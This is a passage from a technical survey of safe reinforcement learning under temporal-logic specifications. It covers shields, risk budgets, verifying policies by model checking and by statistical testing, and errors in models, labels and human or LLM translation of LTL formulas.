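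- With no model at all, the method learns the risks directly, and the guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

All three modes assume that an unsafe action reveals itself within some finite number of steps.

The theorem on total risk requires the backup policy's risk from the start to be below ε, which seems too weak. Suppose ε is 0.1, the first move has an unavoidable risk of 0.09, and the first two thresholds are 0.05 each. The backup policy makes the first move, and the task policy may then take an action with a risk of 0.049, which brings the total to about 0.135 and exceeds ε. A designer can avoid this by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from the budget and dividing the rest among the steps.

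In four test environments with known probabilities, *RECREG* earned higher returns than ProbShield, an earlier method with a budget like the one in robust shielding. In a bomb-avoidance grid world with a safety limit of 0.99, *RECREG* had a return of 26.3 and a 0.997 probability of safety, compared with 19.0 and 0.985 for ProbShield. In theory, ProbShield gives up no reward beyond what the limit requires, but its agent must choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action, which makes learning harder. In one environment, *RECREG*'s measured probability of safety was 0.951, about one standard deviation below the limit of 0.96.

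### Penalising violations instead

The Lagrangian approach, like many methods, does not block any actions. It subtracts λ times the cost of violations from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is above its limit and lowering it otherwise. For the parcel robot with the detour closed, the corridor is worth 0.9 − 0.1λ and staying put is worth 0, so the robot always takes the corridor if λ is below 9 and never does if it is above 9. To keep the risk at 0.05, the robot would have to take the corridor half the time, but a learner that adjusts λ may instead swing between too much risk and none.

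*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds such costs to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. An automaton for each LTL rule emits a cost when the agent breaks the rule. The researchers prove that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or to λ bring little improvement. The theorem does not bound the resulting policy's violations. The table shows results from a driving simulator, averaged over three training runs.

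| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |
| LTL costs, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| LTL costs, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Collision cost only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

The LTL costs reduced collisions, but the spread between runs is about as large as the improvement. The variant without temporal rules (last row) completed at least as much of the route on average, so the benefit of the temporal rules is uncertain. In a second environment, plain PPO hit walls slightly less often (3.7 percent) than the two versions with LTL costs (4.3 and 4.7 percent), and the shielded agent hit them most often (12 percent). Zhang and colleagues say that this shield handled the continuous dynamics poorly,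 and a shield's protection does depend on the accuracy of its model.

The method in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) is closer to a shield. For each automaton state, it works out which labels would lead to a trap. The agent learns one function that predicts an action's expected reward and another that predicts the smallest safety margin the agent will encounter afterwards. Among the actions with a positive predicted margin, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. It also learns from failures by treating places it reached by accident as if they had been its goals.

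They trained agents for five million steps on three simulated robots, with five training runs each. Each cell gives their method's success rate, followed by that of the better of two earlier methods.

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order, no obstacle | 83.8% / 98.8% | 100% / 98.8% | 98.8% / 91.2% |
| One goal, never enter the obstacle | 100% / 3.8% | 95.0% / 15.0% | 85.0% / 8.8% |
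| Avoid the obstacle until the first goal, then visit a second | 60.0% / 2.5% | 97.5% / 0% | 87.5% / 0% |

The earlier methods discouraged violations with large penalties or by ending the episode, and neither approach worked reliably. Success on the tasks with obstacles fell from 75.4 to 4.6 percent when the agent learned the sum of future costs instead of the smallest margin. The 60 percent in the table has a standard deviation of 54.8, which three perfect runs and two complete failures would produce. The method guarantees safety only once learning has converged, and only in a finite model, so the agent can enter the obstacle while it is learning.

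### Limiting the prospect of danger

A limit on the total risk does not restrict how that risk arises. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge in one run out of five and falls off in half of those runs. It stays safe with probability 0.9 overall, but only 0.5 once it is on the ledge. A designer may want to exclude such situations, for instance because a person would have to take over.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express this by nesting one probability inside another:

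P≥0.9 ( G P≥0.6 ( G ¬unsafe ) )

The formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot always remains in states from which its probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.6. The ledge robot violates it because 20 percent of its runs reach a state where that probability is only 0.5.

Finding policies that satisfy PCTL formulas is hard, and for some slightly richer logics it is undecidable. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) defines a fragment called continuing PCTL, which allows nested safety requirements but no "or" between them and no "next". Its algorithm finds a suitable policy whenever the formula can be satisfied with slightly stricter thresholds. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) turns this into a shield with a separate budget for each probability in the formula.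 It proves that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training and that the best policy the shield permits is the best safe one. The shield requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety. It was tested on four environments, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states. Continuing PCTL has no "until" that forces something to happen, so a reward must still specify the task.

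### When the shield blocks the task

A shield built from a safety formula contains no information about the task. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) lists this as a limitation of shields at the time, which accounted for safety but not liveness. When the detour is closed, a shield that forbids all risk keeps the parcel robot in the parcel room, and the robot's probability of delivering drops from 0.72 to 0.

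A shield can prevent the agent from completing its task for several reasons. The safety formula may rule out every way of completing the task, as when the only route leads over stairs the agent must avoid. The risk limit may be lower than the risk of the safest successful policy. Or that policy may be acceptable, but the shield blocks it because its model is too coarse, its intervals are too wide, or it evaluates each action separately. The designer can make the task possible again without accepting more risk only in this last case, by collecting data, refining the model, or using a risk budget for the whole run.

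More training doesn't help in any of these cases. A learner whose success rate stays at zero can't tell whether the task is blocked or just difficult, because it never receives the final reward in either case. If the designer has a model that includes the task, a planner can remove the blocked actions from the product MDP and compute the maximum probability of acceptance before training. If this probability is zero, the task is blocked. Even if it is positive, the shield guarantees only safety, and a separate guarantee is needed for the probability that the learned policy completes the task.

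A controller can also enforce the task along with safety. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barrier functions that change during a run to make a robot recharge periodically or reach a region by a deadline while it is still learning. Their requirements use signal temporal logic, which places time limits on real-valued quantities. The deadline makes enforcement possible because it determines how long the robot can do other things and still finish the task in time.

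## Checking a finished policy, and where its guarantee can fail

A shield limits what a policy may do, but an engineer still has to measure how often the finished policy completes its task. This is easier than finding a good policy because there are no more actions to choose. The engineer can compute the satisfaction probability from a model or estimate it from test runs. Even a correctly calculated figure can be misleading if the model, the labels or the formula is wrong.

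### Computing the probability from a model

Under a given policy π, each state of the product MDP has just one distribution over next states. The product becomes a Markov chain, and the Bellman equation loses its maximum:

V(s, q) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s, q)) · V(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))

A graph search first sets the value to 0 in every state from which the chain cannot reach acceptance. The remaining equations are then linear and have exactly one solution. If the policy chooses actions at random, the chain combines the policy's probabilities with those of the MDP, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes. A parcel robot that chooses between the two routes by tossing a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.76.

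This also works for a neural network, because the program needs only the network's action in each state. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state. The chain therefore contains only states that the policy can reach. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same workflow to language models that choose each action from the current state alone.

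Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used COOL-MC on small neural networks whose weights a language model had written directly as numbers, without training. The MDPs had between 17 and 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel:

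¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U two jobs done

All six attempts ended with a network that satisfies this formula with probability 1. In one attempt, the language model revised a network that already did so, using a list of states where the network had not chosen an optimal action. The revision raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9 to 98.4 percent, but it lowered the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0. This can happen because a single wrong action on the way to the goal can matter more than thousands of wrong actions elsewhere. Model checking detected the failure, and one more revision fixed it. Two other networks, written for the two jobs without the fuel rule, chose optimal actions in only 39 percent of states and still succeeded with probability 1.

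If a policy has its own memory, the chain must include it too. A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a vector of real numbers, so the chain can become too large to build. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) instead sample the memory contents that can occur under the trained policy and estimate the probability of unwanted behaviour with a statistical error bound.

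### Counting successes

Without a model, the engineer can run the policy and count. If all n independent runs succeed, the lower bound on the success probability at confidence 1 − β is β^(1/n), because a policy with a lower probability would succeed n times in a row with probability below β. For 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.997. Each further nine takes about ten times as many runs:

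| Success probability to certify at 95 percent confidence | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

If 800 of 1,000 runs succeed, the exact method for proportions gives a lower bound of about 0.778 on the probability of success. This calculation does not depend on how many states the system has, so counting successful runs works for systems far too large for a model checker.

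The runs must be independent. Suppose someone locks or unlocks the parcel room once each morning, and the engineer tests the detour 1,000 times in one day. The room is open that day with probability 0.8. If it is open, every run succeeds, and the engineer reports a lower bound of 0.997 for a policy that succeeds with probability 0.8. The bound is wrong because the 1,000 runs contain only one observation of the lock.

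The engineer must also choose the policy before the test. Suppose twenty policies each succeed with probability just under 0.99, and the engineer runs each one 299 times. Each policy has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding on every run, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 64 percent. An engineer who keeps the policy with the best record should therefore test it again on new runs.

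### Runs that stop before the verdict

Every test run has to stop at some step T. By then the automaton may have accepted or entered its trap state, but it may also have done neither. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) discusses a three-valued logic, LTL₃, in which the formula then has the value "?", as in the output of a monitor. Such a run is neither a success nor a failure, so

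Pr(accepted by step T) ≤ Pr_π(φ) ≤ 1 − Pr(trapped by step T)

The table applies this to the parcel robot.

| Route and last step | Accepted | Trapped | Undecided | Bounds on the satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, step 2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Detour, step 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Detour, step 11 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 to 1 |

An engineer who estimates the success probability from test runs, instead of computing it exactly, counts undecided runs as failures for the lower bound and as successes for the upper bound. If 720 of 1,000 corridor runs are accepted, 80 end in a fall on the stairs and 200 are undecided, the success probability lies between about 0.69 and 0.94 at 95 percent confidence.

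Leaving out the undecided runs would be a serious mistake. The corridor's success rate would be 720 out of 800, or 90 percent, and the detour's would be 100 percent, because the detour never leads to the trap state.

Longer runs can settle some undecided cases, but not these, in which the robot is waiting outside the locked room. If the engineer knows the lock is permanent, those runs count as failures and the corridor's estimate becomes 0.72.

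### Monitors during operation

A monitor can also run alongside a deployed robot. When the monitor reports that the task is complete, the controller can start the next job. When it reports that completion has become impossible, the robot can stop, call a person, or do whatever remaining work is still possible.

A designer can also get a verdict outside the locked room by adding a deadline, after which an undelivered parcel counts as a failure. If a model is available, the monitor can also display V(s, q), the current probability of success under the policy in use. For the corridor policy, this probability starts at 0.72, then rises to 0.9 when the robot picks up the parcel or falls to 0 when it finds the room locked. An operator could set an alarm for values below 0.5, for example. This warning comes earlier than the automaton's verdict, but its accuracy depends on the model's accuracy.

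### When the model does not match the world

Suppose cleaners wax the corridor floor, and the robot now ends up on the stairs 15 percent of the time instead of 10. The corridor policy's success probability drops from 0.72 to 0.68, but the model checker still computes 0.72 because it uses the old model. Small errors can also add up over longer tasks. If the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε at each step, its probability of success within H steps can be off by up to H · ε. An error of 0.001 per step allows an error of up to 0.1 over 100 steps.

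A missing transition can do more damage than an inaccurate one. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery agent that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the agent has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A proof based on this model would not hold in the warehouse, even though it would be valid for the model.

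That case is hypothetical, but Gross measured a similar failure. Six networks completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked them, unchanged, in a model where the taxi had to complete a third job. Four of the six succeeded with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two models are identical until the end of the second job, and the original formula required nothing after that point.

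Probability intervals are one remedy, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use Storm with them. Intervals protect only against errors that the designer allowed for, so they don't help if the model rules out the forklift entirely. Delgrange objects to training a policy first and verifying it afterwards, and proposes that agents keep estimating how far their model departs from the world and mark poorly explored routes as uncertified. This is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution.

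The engineer can also do a simple check by comparing the model's predicted success probability with the observed success rate. Suppose the model gives the detour a success probability of 0.8, but only 30 of the first 50 deliveries succeed. If the model were right and the runs were independent, the probability of 30 or fewer successes would be less than one in a thousand. This result is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model, but it doesn't identify the error.

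### When the labels are wrong

The mathematics assumes that the label "goal" is true exactly when the robot is at the goal. In practice, the label may come from a camera and a classifier, which can be wrong.

False positives are especially harmful for co-safe formulas because acceptance is permanent. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports the delivery point with probability 0.001 at each step, independently. After 1,000 steps away from that point, the automaton for F d has accepted by mistake with probability 0.63. A false report of stairs is also permanent for ¬u U d, since it sends the automaton to its trap state. A missed detection does less harm if the robot stays where it is, because the next reading can correct it.

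A designer can require three positive readings in a row, F (d ∧ X d ∧ X X d), which is still co-safe. If the errors are independent, the probability of a false acceptance within 1,000 steps falls to about one in a million. But a poster that looks like the delivery point will cause a false positive in every frame, so the extra readings won't help. If the same classifier counts the successes in test runs, those runs won't expose the problem, so someone should check at least a sample of deliveries by other means.

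He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, study a shield that depends on learned labels. They write specifications in scLTL because progression makes them easy to monitor, but the shield has to look ahead in a learned model of the environment, where a neural network predicts whether each imagined state is a violation. They point out that an inaccurate network labels some safe states unsafe and some unsafe states safe. If it labels every state unsafe, the shield prevents the exploration that would correct the network. They therefore leave the shield off until the network's error stops falling. They report fewer violations during training and test results comparable to those of earlier shields, but they give up the formal guarantee.

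Another approach puts uncertainty about labels into the model. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, give each state a probability distribution over labels. The probability of moving to s′ and finding label l′ there is

P(s′ | s, a) · p_L(s′, l′)

where p_L(s′, l′) is the probability of that label in s′. If the parcel is in its room only 70 percent of the time, p holds there with probability 0.7. Their algorithm learns a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability without knowing either factor in advance. However, it assumes that the agent observes its current state and label correctly, so it covers a parcel that may be missing but not a camera that may be mistaken. Misreadings require a model in which the true state is hidden from the agent, and planning in such models is much harder.

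### When people misread the formula

Even with a perfect model and perfect labels, the formula may not express what its author intended. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. They asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English and short English sentences into LTL.

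| Group | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out a G. Tasks that need no G avoid this error, but other reported errors affect co-safe formulas directly. Half of the first group of students, and nine of the eleven in the second, read φ U ψ as if ψ never had to happen. Under that reading, ¬u U d does not require a delivery. Another error was to write (x U y) ∧ F z instead of x U (y ∧ F z). For the parcel robot, the incorrect form gives (¬u U p) ∧ F d, which does not enforce the order of p and d.

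People also struggle to judge what a specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, showed 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants had to say whether every plan that met it would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. They tended to answer that every plan would win, and when a specification allowed a loss they were wrong more often than right. Presenting the formula as indented English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were also overconfident.

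*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples helps. Before answering, some of the 55 participants drew three winning paths that met the specification, or one losing path. One group also received automatic feedback on whether its paths met the specification. Accuracy was 62 percent for people who drew no paths, 66 percent for those who drew paths without feedback and 67 percent for those who drew them with feedback. These differences were not significant. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 45 percent.

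Neither experiment used co-safe LTL, and the time limits of signal temporal logic are awkward to trace by hand. But MIT News quotes Siu as saying that the rule sets in the first experiment were much shorter than those of any real system.

### When software mistranslates the request

A language model can write the formula from English instead. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,475 formulas, each with four English versions. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Without examples in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 67.7 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 62.8 percent. On instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude was correct 48.4 percent of the time.

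Most of these formulas are random combinations of operators, with up to 80 symbols, and accuracy fell as they became larger, more deeply nested or harder to turn into an automaton. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. Some failures were due to faulty English. The researchers reviewed by hand the sentences that no model could translate, and they rewrote 29.3 percent of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. These figures are for models from the first half of 2026, and later models may do better.

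Once a robot instruction had been translated into the correct formula, the remaining steps rarely failed. The software found a controller for 97.3 percent of the correctly translated instructions that it supported, and every one of these controllers satisfied its formula.

The typical errors are easy to overlook. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports formulas with the "if" and "then" parts swapped. For a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while others listen, the models' formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. In the tests in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which used older models, the main problem was matching words to the right propositions. Without examples, GPT-4o was right only 8.3 percent of the time, and its errors often came from using names that did not exist in the given context.

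Software can force a language model's output to follow a grammar. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines this with relevant examples in the prompt and reports large gains for small language models. The same technique could restrict a model's output to scLTL, which would guarantee that the formula is co-safe but not that it is the intended one.

Some instructions have no single correct translation. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined the data sets used to test translators and found instructions such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." The word "first" might forbid visiting AP2 before AP1, but the reference formulas allow it. They removed 60 sentences with this kind of ambiguity from two data sets, about 31 percent of the total.

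### Reviewing a formula by its traces

Bayat and colleagues use a program to translate the formula into English by fixed rules, then ask the user to approve the translation. People read LTL more accurately than they write it, but a user can still miss a mistake. The program renders φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds", and a user who thinks that ψ need never happen can approve that sentence. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of the user's check to future work.

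Example traces avoid such wording. Saha and colleagues have several language models write candidate formulas and turn each into an automaton. A program then finds traces that one candidate accepts and another rejects, and a language model judges which of them fit the original text. The candidates are revised based on those judgements until they largely agree. On the two data sets without ambiguous sentences, the method was right 96.4 and 100 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 and 97.4 percent for a single prompt with examples.

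They also tried it on Virginia's driving laws, whose sections average 273 words. For each of 106 formulas, human reviewers looked at one short trace that violated the formula and decided whether it also broke the law. It did in 89 cases. A formula can pass this test and still be wrong about other traces.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) put the questions to the user. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the traces labelled so far. It picks two of them and finds a trace that only one accepts. The user says whether that behaviour is acceptable, and the program discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. For the parcel robot, the trace {d}, {p} separates the intended formula from (¬u U p) ∧ F d. The user only has to decide whether visiting the delivery point and then picking up the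 parcel counts as a delivery.

The program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, up to 5.1 million of them. One target, ¬n U (f ∧ F g), is close to the parcel task. After ten initial traces, identifying it took 6.2 more answers on average, or 2.5 if the program asked only about behaviour possible in the given environment.

But the "user" in these experiments was a program that had the target formula and always answered correctly. One wrong answer would permanently eliminate the correct formula. The search also assumed that the target's size was known to within one symbol. Judging whether a trace does what one wants is a different task from working out what a formula permits, so the poor results of Hurley and colleagues may not apply here, but only a study with real users could settle that.

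After the search, the program can test its final formula on P fresh random traces. If the formula agrees with the user's answers on all of them, its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. For 1,000 traces and 95 percent confidence, this bound is 0.003, the same as for 1,000 successful runs of a policy. The bound applies only to traces drawn in the same way as the test traces, so if the test traces rarely include the stairs, the formula may still be wrong on traces that do.
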